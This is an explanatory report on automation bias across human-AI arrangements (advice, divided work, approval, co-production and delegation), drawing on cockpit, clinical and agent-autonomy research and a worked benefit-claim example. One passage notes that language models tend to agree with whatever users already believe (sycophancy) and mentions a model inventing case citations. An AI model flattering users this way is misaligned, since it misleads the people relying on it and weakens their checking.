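# Types of human-AI arrangement, from advice to co-production, and their exposure to automation bias

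## What automation bias is and why the arrangement matters

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system over contrary evidence, or over one's own correct judgement. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and it now matters wherever people work with AI systems. How much damage it does depends partly on the arrangement, meaning how a person and an AI system share a task. The system may advise the person, handle some of the cases, do work that the person then approves, or produce the result together with the person, and the person has a different judgement to make in each arrangement.

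Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads wrist X-rays, and the tool misses a hairline fracture on one film. In one department, the radiologist reads the film and writes down "fracture" before she opens the tool's result, which is "no fracture". She sees that the two answers disagree, so she goes back to the film, though she may still talk herself out of her correct reading. In another department, the same tool drafts the report and the radiologist signs it. The draft is well written and describes a normal wrist, and she has no reading of her own yet to compare it with. To catch the mistake, she would have to read the film as though the draft did not exist, and the hospital bought the tool to save her that work.

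A radiologist who reads an image before seeing any AI output has an unaided answer to compare with the tool's result. If she and the tool both miss a fracture, however, their answers agree and nobody looks again. A tool described as a "second opinion" may also show its result before the person has formed an opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) compared two such workflows in radiology, one that displayed the AI's inferences from the start and one that withheld them until the reader had made a provisional decision. Committing first did not lengthen the task, which is encouraging for anyone worried about added time. Readers who had to commit first also found the advice less useful, but this result is harder to interpret, since advice that arrives after someone has made up their mind may feel less useful whether or not it is right.

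### The errors and their opposites

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases despite contradictory evidence. An everyday example is a driver who believes a navigation app over a road sign. Observers can see only the errors this tendency produces, which researchers divide into two kinds.

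A commission error is acting on automated output that is wrong, as when the driver turns into the closed street because the app's route goes that way. Kahn and her co-authors give a much graver example, in which a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system was not AI, but its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, which meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

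An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a writer sends a letter with "form" where "from" should be because the spell checker did not underline it. Kahn and colleagues classify driver-assistance accidents as omission errors. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Omission errors are harder to guard against than wrong recommendations, because there is no output that could look odd to the person.

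Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong. For example, someone might paste a mistranslated sentence into an email despite knowing the language well enough to have noticed the error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also count handing a task to a system that should not have it as over-reliance. They distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust guides a person's intention to rely on a system, but people also rely on systems to save time or to get through a heavy workload. A manager who finds in a survey that staff have only modest trust in a tool therefore learns little about how often they accept its mistakes.

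Under-reliance is rejecting AI output when it is right, as when the driver ignores the app's detour and sits in the traffic jam. Researchers call the attitude behind much of it algorithm aversion. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum and calls automation bias often the more dangerous of the two. The spectrum describes attitudes fairly well but behaviour poorly, because the same person can accept a wrong answer and later reject a right one. Their average rate of agreement with the system would hide both mistakes. Making people more sceptical of all AI output may therefore only replace one error with the other.

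Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A writer and a spell checker often achieve this, because the software catches "recieve" and the writer catches "form" typed for "from". The pair has to beat its better member, not just the unaided person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues in which the pairing fell well short of this standard. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

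The physicians had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, yet they gained almost nothing from it. Under-reliance is an obvious possible explanation. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may have prompted the model badly, but they tested neither possibility. This was also a single trial with six cases, and newer models have long since overtaken the one it used. The trial fell short of the goal some researchers call hybrid intelligence, in which people and AI combine different strengths, achieve more together than either could separately, and learn from each other as they go.

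### What the cockpit studies found

By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions as well as flying the aircraft. In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of these highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. They traced both to a mental shortcut in which people use the automation's display as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on it instead of checking for themselves.

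Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one such trial. Pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During their preparation, they were reminded that five other indicators could confirm or rule out an engine fire. When the alert system then falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in the simulations afterwards "remembered" several indicators that had confirmed the fire, and used them to justify the shutdown, although those indicators had not been there. The pilots were presumably sincere, so asking people whether they check an AI system's output may not reveal whether they do. Mosier also reports that pilots who felt more accountable for their dealings with the automation verified it more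 often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, describes an experiment that examined whether the pilots would have made the same omission errors without the automation. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

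Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screens. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aided group in this experiment did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. A manager who saw only these totals would have had good reason to keep the aid, but wouldn't have learned that its failures had become much harder to catch. People can evidently also over-rely on a system without overrating its reliability. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, and they still made errors by following it. These commission errors correlated with a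 belief that following the aid improved accuracy and with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring (both correlations were around 0.6).

The comparison also helps to separate automation bias from complacency, which is too little monitoring, as when a night guard stops watching the cameras because nothing ever happens. Skitka could rule out that the students were inattentive in general, since the unaided group caught nearly everything. She could not rule out that the aid itself made people inattentive, which may explain many omission errors. Commission errors show the difference between the two ideas more clearly. A person who reads the gauge, sees that it contradicts the instruction and follows the instruction anyway has monitored well and still shows automation bias. Getting people to look more often would help the guard but not someone who looks and then defers.

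Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, tested several obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member, training people that they must verify every instruction, and printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. The participants were students on a simplified task, not airline crews, but Skitka mentions a parallel study in which pilots flying in pairs also showed the bias. These results give reason to doubt safeguards that only add a person or a reminder to the end of a process.

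### From flight decks to hospitals and language models

Medicine was the next field to take up the problem, through clinical decision support, software that offers clinicians alerts, risk estimates or diagnoses. A laboratory analyser gives the physician a number to interpret, but decision support, as Sánchez points out, supplies the interpretation itself. Checking therefore takes much more work. Skitka's students could detect a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, while a physician who wants to check a suggested diagnosis has to repeat much of the diagnosis.

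The medical work also raises doubt about whether "automation bias" is the right name. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Skitka had concluded that the bias is unique to automated settings, but she compared an automated aid with no aid, not with a human adviser, so her design could not show this. Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure. If so, reminding them that the advice comes from only a machine is unlikely to help much.

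Anchoring is another ordinary habit that is easy to confuse with automation bias. In anchoring, the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. A buyer who has seen a high asking price, for example, values the house higher than one who has not. The anchor can come from anywhere, and its effect is often partial, so a loss adjuster who would have said £500 sees the software's £900 and settles on £700. Automation bias concerns only automated output, and it includes omission errors, where there is no answer to act as an anchor. The two overlap when the AI's answer comes first. When the person's own answer comes first, anchoring can instead produce under-reliance on the AI. Goh and colleagues offered this as one explanation for their physicians' results. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output therefore risks under-reliance, and whether that risk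 is worth taking depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong.

Language models produce a different kind of output from earlier automated systems. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an answer may be partly correct, or may concern a question with no agreed standard of correctness, such as a career choice. The models write with the same fluency and confidence whether or not they are right, and they tend to agree with whatever the user already believes, which is known as sycophancy. In one well-known incident, lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Fluent prose plausibly makes automation bias worse, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

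Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The yearly number of such cases grew as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, while they remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. The increase seems to reflect wider use more than growing credulity, but reported incidents are a rough guide at best and do not settle the question.

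### The arrangement as a source of risk

Unlike a cockpit alert, which does one job, a language model can give a lawyer a second opinion on one contract in the morning and draft the next in the afternoon. One can therefore infer little about how an organisation's staff check the output from which product they use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "human-AI configuration" as one of twelve risks in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), document AI 600-1. NIST defines the term as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead the person to anthropomorphise the system, become emotionally entangled with it, or experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias or over-reliance.

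The definition covers errors in both directions. According to NIST, experts may be needlessly averse to generative AI and forgo its benefits, while other users may come to over-rely on it as it grows more complex and more reliable. A more reliable system makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives people less reason to keep checking, so they may be more likely to miss the ones that remain. The definition does not sort configurations into types or identify which ones lead to aversion or over-reliance, so a hospital could not use it to determine whether the drafting tool is riskier than the second reader.

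To find that out, the hospital has to answer three questions about each department. Which type of arrangement do the staff actually use? Who judges what, and in particular, does anyone look at the film itself or only at the text of the report? And how exposed is the arrangement, meaning how likely is a wrong output to get past the person who is supposed to catch it?

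## The published classifications and the four types used here

The hospital first asks which type of arrangement its staff use. There is no standard answer, because researchers classify arrangements in different ways. Some go by how much of the job the machine does, and others by which part of the job it does, who works with whom, how they exchange information, or what role the user keeps. The tool that drafts X-ray reports can therefore count as highly automated in one scheme and only as assistance in another.

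### How much the computer does, and which part of the job

The best-known scale is the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on controlling underwater vehicles with a computer's help. At level one, the person does everything. At levels two to four, the computer lists options or recommends one, and the person decides. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes the choice in time. From level seven upwards, it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

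Levels five and six are adjacent on the scale, but inattention blocks the machine's action at level five and allows it at level six. Suppose an infusion pump calculates a new dose while the nurse is busy with another patient. If she has to confirm the new dose, the old one continues until she does. If the pump goes ahead unless she objects within a minute, the new dose reaches the patient even if it is wrong. The difference shrinks if she confirms everything out of habit.

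The idea of ranking automation by levels spread well beyond submarines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that companies build for internal use, traces the idea from Sheridan and Verplank to the SAE levels of driving automation and then to recent levels for AI systems. The driving levels show that a simple scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

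A single level of automation cannot describe a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A navigation app, for example, gathers traffic data and calculates routes by itself, recommends a route that the driver may refuse, and leaves the steering to the driver.

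Splitting the job this way helps show where a mistake enters. A radiologist can look at the film and disagree with a tool that recommends the wrong diagnosis, but if software decides which films she sees, she cannot correct a mistake about one it withheld. Parasuraman and colleagues also came closer than most to addressing over-reliance, since complacency is one of their main criteria for judging a design.

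*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that varied which functions a computer performed in a fast-changing control task. Automating the execution of decisions improved performance while the system worked, but people recovered less well when it failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This was one laboratory task with a computer far simpler than a language model, but it is a reason to doubt that sharing a task more closely is always better. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that shows a more general pattern. Automating information gathering, analysis or action tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision.

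### Who works together, and how they exchange information

Most schemes assume one person and one machine. *A Brief Taxonomy of Hybrid Intelligence* (Pescetelli, 2021), which concerns forecasting, instead uses one axis for people and one for algorithms. The first runs from a single person to a connected group. The second runs through increasingly sophisticated algorithms, which can act as assistants, peers, facilitators or operators of the whole system. Group size also matters for over-reliance. If ten analysts consult the same model before pooling their forecasts, they could all repeat its mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

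Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, studied the order of events in AI-assisted decisions. They searched five databases for relevant experiments published between 2013 and June 2023, and narrowed 3,770 records to 105 articles. For each experiment, they recorded who made a prediction, who showed what to whom and who decided. They found seven recurring patterns in the resulting 131 sequences.

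| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person gives a preliminary answer, sees the AI's answer, then decides | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | The person has to ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies something relevant, such as a risk score, but no direct answer | 16 |
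| Delegation | The person or the AI decides whether to hand the decision to the other | 9 |
| User-guided adjustment | The person corrects the AI or changes what it works from | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then offers an answer | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. AI-first assistance was more than twice as common as AI-follow assistance overall, and in healthcare the counts were 14 and 4. The person makes the final decision in both patterns, but only AI-follow assistance requires them to answer before seeing the AI's answer, like the radiologist who writes down "fracture" first.

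These figures describe what researchers built for experiments, often with non-expert participants, so they are a poor guide to workplace practice. The search also ended before most of the research on language models was published. It covered choices between fixed options, which may be why no pattern corresponds to a person reviewing a drafted report or a block of code.

"Delegation" also covers very different amounts of supervision in these studies. In some, people handed a decision to the AI without seeing its answer and could not supervise it later. Investors, for example, gave it part of their money to invest. In another, the AI decided who should take each case, but the person could object and take the case back. So a manager who learns only that an organisation "delegates to AI" does not know whether anyone checks the result.

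The A²C framework, which Tariq and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Irons and colleagues used, is a simpler classification with three modes. In automation, the AI completes the task, including the decision. In augmentation, the AI gives information or recommendations to a person, who decides. In collaboration, the person and the AI exchange information over a sustained period until they reach a decision.

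Irons and colleagues count an arrangement as collaboration only if information flows in both directions and each round builds on the last, with both sides adapting what they do. Someone who asks a chatbot for five slogans, dislikes them and asks for five more is only repeating a request. The framework has no obvious place for the tool that drafts X-ray reports, because the AI does nearly all the work, which suggests automation, but the radiologist has the final say, which suggests augmentation.

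Control engineers have long made a related distinction between sharing control and trading it. When control is shared, the driver and the car work on the same task at the same time, as when the car nudges the steering wheel while the driver steers. When control is traded, they take turns, as when the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, are still debating which of the two better avoids the pitfalls of automation, more than forty years after the undersea work.

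Arrangements also differ in who takes the initiative. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) combines initiative with autonomy to define four patterns: instruction, delegation, assistance and co-creation. Initiative probably matters most for omission errors. When software underlines spelling mistakes unprompted, people may take the absence of a line as proof that a word is right, whereas people who have to ask for a spelling check know that the text is unchecked until they ask.

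### What role the user of an AI agent keeps

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing files. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role the user keeps. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed the agent to work without the user. They distinguish this from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. They also distinguish it from the range of actions an agent can take, since an agent that can use only a calculator may stop for instructions less often than one with many tools.

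Feng and colleagues illustrate each of their five levels with the same agent and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

- As an operator, the user plans the work, chooses the sources and downloads the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent drafts, and the two divide the tasks. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user can rewrite the agent's contributions or take over its work at any time.
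- As a consultant, the user answers questions about preferences and directions while the agent leads. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over or to edit the output freely.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or wants a signature for an important action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

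The approver in this example supplies a password for an analysis tool and confirms that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. The agent chooses the datasets by itself and ignores articles that it cannot open. The approver never judges the evidence, though it affects the report's accuracy far more than the format does. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level and leave open how to prevent it. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

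One proposed way to measure an agent's level is to let it try a set of tasks alone, then add more and more help from a user until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs, but not whether the user notices its wrong answers. A more capable agent might need less help but make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The role names can also cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sets these levels beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the role of the AI instead of the user. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the person whom the agent calls on. A company policy that permits agents "up to consultant level" could therefore be read in two quite different ways.

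### Taxonomies built from collected cases

Some researchers start from collected examples instead of a theory of control. Fabri, Häckel and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Human-AI Hybrids*, developed their taxonomy from the literature and a sample of 101 human-AI hybrids, their term for people and AI systems that work closely together. They drew on a theory that treats people and technology as separate things that become entangled in use. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to derive archetypes that show the range of roles an AI system can play.

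Fabri and colleagues included real-world applications as well as published research, so their sample is closer to ordinary practice than a set of laboratory experiments. But a cluster analysis can only group cases by the features that researchers have recorded. If they have not recorded whether the person answers before seeing the AI's output, two arrangements that differ in this respect can end up in the same group. An archetype can also be common without being safe, because how often features occur together does not by itself show how often people accept wrong output.

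*Hybrid Intelligence in Action* (Ciftci, Stahmann and Janiesch, 2025), a paper from the European Conference on Information Systems, presents a later taxonomy. It covers how people and AI systems interact, how they balance control and what capabilities each contributes. Ciftci and colleagues want the taxonomy to help designers get more out of combining the two, and they assume that the combination can outperform either alone. This is possible, but Goh's trial shows that giving physicians access to an AI system is not enough to achieve it.

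Classifications for one field often sort by subject, which is practical for people in that field but of little help here. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies and found four categories: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Their decision-support category includes both a language model that writes disaster response plans for people to validate and a system in which volunteers label a small share of crisis-related tweets so that a model can classify the rest. People review the planning system's output before anyone acts on it, but they may never see most of the tweet system's output.

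### What a single scale of autonomy hides

These schemes are fairly similar at the extremes. Nearly all those that describe control distinguish between a person who decides with some help and a machine that acts alone. The schemes differ in the middle, where a person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

A single scale of autonomy is still a reasonable starting point, especially if the concern is what an agent might do before anyone can intervene. A wrong action usually does more damage if nobody can stop it, and a number is easy to write into a policy. The TrustX framework uses the five user roles this way, requiring stricter controls at higher levels. Irons and colleagues also cite research that links high levels of automation to complacency.

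Over-reliance does not follow the scale closely. AI-first and AI-follow assistance sit at the same level because in both the AI recommends and the person decides, but AI-first assistance gives the person no unaided answer to compare with the recommendation. Over-reliance also occurs at low levels. Skitka's automated aid only announced events and recommended responses, yet her students followed most of its wrong instructions. *Defining AI Agents* associates the risk of over-reliance with level one of the scale by Morris and colleagues, near the bottom.

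At the other end, Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which needs a user's approval to earn money poses similar risks to one which earns it alone if the approval takes one click, though the second may look more dangerous. A scale also describes split workloads poorly. If software settles 60% of insurance claims alone and staff settle the other 40% without it, no claim is handled at the average level.

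More automation does not always mean less human control. In *A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence*, Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues (2023) compare four patterns on twelve dimensions, including what staff learn and how the organisation changes. With the human "out of the loop", the AI works alone. With the human "on the loop", a person judges the output of a heavily automated process. With the human "in the loop", human judgement enters throughout. They treat the fourth pattern, hybrid intelligence, as a special case of working in the loop, in which designers aim for both a high degree of automation in the subtasks and a high degree of human control. A given product may not achieve both, but a single scale from "human" to "machine" cannot represent a design that aims for both.

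Few of these classifications were meant to predict over-reliance. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to control underwater vehicles, Gomez and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary, and Feng and colleagues wanted developers to choose autonomy deliberately. Parasuraman and colleagues did consider complacency, but their model has no separate setting for whether a person thinks before or after seeing the machine's answer. A category's name is therefore weak evidence about how many wrong outputs people will accept.

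### The four working types

The four working types differ in what can stop a wrong output before it has consequences. They are a synthesis of the published schemes. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has validated them as a set. A company that translates safety manuals, for example, could use any of the four.

In advisory use, the AI offers an answer or opinion on a case and the person decides it. The translator writes each sentence herself and consults the AI's version before or after. If the AI has turned "do not open" into "open", the mistake reaches the manual only if she copies it or changes her own version to match.

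In divided work, the AI decides some cases or subtasks and a person decides the rest. The software might translate the product descriptions while the translator handles the warnings, much as some screening programmes let software decide low-risk scans. This differs from advisory use, where a person decides every case. If nobody reviews the AI's share, the company relies on having split the work carefully, because a warning hidden in a product description would be printed unchecked.

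In approval, the AI does the work or proposes an action, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. For example, the software translates the whole manual and the translator signs it off. Unlike in divided work, a person has to approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Approval is easier to confuse with advisory use, since both end with a human decision, and AI-first assistance comes very close to approval. The difference is that in approval the person only has to respond to an answer, not produce one. Reviewing a form with the diagnosis already filled in is therefore approval, even if the software labels the diagnosis a "suggestion".

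In integrated co-production, the person and the AI build the result together over many exchanges, so nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. The translator asks for a passage, rewrites half of it, has the AI match the rest to her wording, and then changes a term used throughout the chapter. Some studies of office work call such workers "cyborgs". Unlike co-production, approval requires an identifiable piece of AI work that someone could accept or reject. After twenty exchanges there may be no such piece, and a mistake from the third may survive because the translator has built her own sentences on it.

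Delegation is the extreme case, in which the person passes on the AI's result without checking its substance. A translator who corrects only the typing errors in an AI translation of a manual and sends it to the printer has delegated the translation, even though the company's records show that she approved it. Any of the other types can become delegation without a change in the software or the job description. The test is whether anyone compared the content with something other than the AI's output, such as the original manual.

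The following table gives the closest equivalents in the published schemes. "None" means that a scheme has no separate category for the type.

| Scheme | Advisory use | Divided work | Approval | Integrated co-production | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 2–4 | None | Levels 5–6 | None | Levels 7–10 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automated analysis, human decision | Different functions for person and machine | Automated decision that needs consent | None | Automated decision and action |
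| Gomez and colleagues | AI-first, AI-follow, request-driven and secondary assistance | Delegation of selected cases | None | Dialogue and user-guided adjustment, in part | Delegation without sight of the answer |
| A²C, as used by Irons and colleagues | Augmentation | None | None | Collaboration | Automation |
| *Human-AI Collaboration* | Assistance | None | Instruction or delegation, if the person checks the result | Co-creation | Instruction or delegation, if nobody checks |
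| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Collaborator, if the two split the tasks | Consultant; approver, for actions that need a signature | Collaborator, if both rework the same text | Observer; approver, for everything else |
| Sherson and colleagues | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop | Hybrid intelligence | Out of the loop |

Some of these matches are loose. Sheridan and Verplank's levels seven to ten count as delegation only if nobody reviews the action afterwards. A person who reads the computer's notice at level seven and can still undo the action is approving it late. The table omits Pescetelli's scheme, the disaster categories and the two taxonomies of hybrids because they sort by other properties, and a single category in any of them could contain several of the four types.

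In many workplaces, people use a single AI product in more than one of these ways. In one afternoon, a programmer may ask an agent for an opinion on a design (advisory use), approve its changes to the payment code (approval) and have it write tests that the programmer never opens (delegation). It therefore makes more sense to classify each task than the tool.

Two arrangements correctly classified as the same type can still differ a lot in their exposure to automation bias. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on how much time people need to resist a wrong AI prediction. Both conditions were advisory use, but participants disagreed with incorrect predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

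## Tracing who judges what in an arrangement

A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report and one who reads the film first both make the final decision, so knowing who decides reveals little about what either of them judges. It helps more to split the task into stages and find out who does what at each one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) do this for research by recording who performs each activity and who may make the decisions that follow from it. In one system they describe, AI agents run the research, but a human researcher controls whether it continues past certain checkpoints. Judging exposure to automation bias also requires knowing what happens if the person does nothing and how much of the raw evidence they can still see.

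### Seven stages and four questions

Consider an invented claim for disability benefit. Daniel, a former warehouse worker with a spinal injury, qualifies if he cannot walk 200 metres on most days. His file is sixty pages long. On page 41, his physiotherapist writes that he can walk 200 metres "on a good day", and other entries show that he has about one good day a week. The benefit office's software shortens the physiotherapist's sentence to "can walk 200 metres" and concludes that he does not qualify, which is wrong. The official handling the claim could catch this mistake at any of seven stages:

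1. Framing the question: the rule asks what Daniel can do on most days, not what he has ever managed.
2. Gathering evidence: someone assembles the file and decides whether to ask for more, such as a diary of his symptoms.
3. Interpreting it: someone works out what "on a good day" means for the rule.
4. Listing options: the office could award the benefit, refuse it, award it for a year or ask the physiotherapist a question.
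5. Choosing between them.
6. Justifying the choice in a letter to Daniel.
7. Checking the decision against the file.

A trace should start by recording who acts first at each stage. A worker interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described how "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point" for a professional's decision. The professional may still disagree with the recommendation, but she is then correcting the AI's answer rather than forming her own.

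The next step is to record what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls a human "on the loop" if the decision takes effect unless they step in. If Daniel's refusal goes out on Friday unless the official objects, the office's records may not show whether she agreed with it or was on holiday.

The third question is how much of the raw evidence the person can still see. An official who has only the software's summary cannot recover the omitted words "on a good day", however carefully she reads it.

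The last thing to record is who can reverse the result, and how. Zheng and colleagues point out that a participant may be able to identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work. For example, a junior official may be able to add a comment to the file but not hold back the letter. Daniel can appeal, but a letter stating confidently that he can walk 200 metres may discourage him from doing so.

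The early stages are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems often exercise authority at this point, for example by turning a person's need into a predicted cost. *Definition drives design* (2022), which discusses AI and disability benefits, argues that it is inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility directly, but that it could help considerably with reviewing and synthesising the evidence. Even with this seemingly cautious division of labour, an official in Daniel's case will probably refuse the claim herself if she relies on the synthesis, because it contains the mistake.

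### One claim in four arrangements

In advisory use, the official reads the file and decides, and the software gives its recommendation before or after she forms a view. She has every document, so the mistake harms Daniel only if she misses page 41 herself or lets the recommendation override her reading of it.

In divided work, the software settles the claims it classes as clear and sends the others to officials. It classes Daniel's as a clear refusal, so no official sees it. The harm from unreviewed errors depends on which outcomes the software may settle alone. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Under that rule, Daniel's claim would reach an official. The unreviewed errors would be mistaken awards, which cost the public money but do not leave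 a disabled person without support.

In an approval arrangement, the software reads the file and drafts both the refusal and the letter. The official can sign, edit or reject the drafts. The official can also open the file with one click, but the drafts make sense without it.

In integrated co-production, the official works through the claim with a chatbot. She asks for a timeline of the injury, then for every entry about walking, and the list includes a faulty entry, "can walk 200 metres". She asks about the claimant's medication, writes a paragraph on his pain, has the chatbot tighten it and asks for arguments on the other side. By the time she decides, several of her own sentences rely on the faulty entry.

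The table shows who does the work at each stage. For divided work, it covers only the claims that the software settles.

| | Advisory use | Divided work | Approval | Integrated co-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Official | Whoever designed the split | Software, within office rules | Both |
| Gathering evidence | Official | Software | Software | Both |
| Interpreting it | Official, with the software's view available | Software | Software | Both |
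| Listing options | Official | Software | Software, which presents one | Both |
| Choosing | Official | Software | Official accepts, edits or rejects | Official |
| Justifying | Official | Software | Software drafts, official signs | Both |
| Checking | Official | Nobody, unless the office samples claims | Official, if she opens the file | Official, if she returns to the file |
| If the official does nothing | No decision | The decision takes effect | The claim waits, unless a deadline triggers the letter | The work stops |
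| Formal authority to decide | Official | The office | Official | Official |
| Real influence | Official, but partly the software if its answer comes first | The software and whoever designed the split | Mostly the software | Shared, and hard to apportion |

The last two rows differ most under approval. The official has full authority to award Daniel the benefit, but the software has framed the question, read the evidence and chosen which option to show her.

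### When the person with authority has little influence

Economists studied this gap long before anyone worried about language models. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability E. Otherwise she depends on a subordinate, who has a proposal with probability e. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

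E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of the best choice and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's proposal. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If an official has time to read three files in ten properly, and the software always makes a recommendation, the software effectively decides 70% of the claims.

The superior in this model approves proposals she has not examined because choosing blindly would be worse, not because she is lazy or biased. She does so more often when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, software has no career to advance, but the argument still holds if the software has information the superior lacks and its proposals are sometimes wrong. This implies that telling an overloaded official to be more critical will achieve little unless she also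 gets time to read the proposals.

Polish job centres came close to this situation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a scoring system, introduced in 2014, that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different entitlements to help. The government meant it to be advisory, and clerks had the final say. Early statistics suggest that clerks kept the system's result in just over 99% of cases, mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. The software also constrained them before it produced a score, because they had to match each person's account of the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set answers.

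A low override rate does not prove that people are accepting wrong output, because they would rarely need to override a system that is right 99% of the time. In Poland, 80% of job centres wanted the system changed, which was separate evidence of a problem. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses override rates to judge whether human oversight is only nominal, so its ratings are open to the same doubt.

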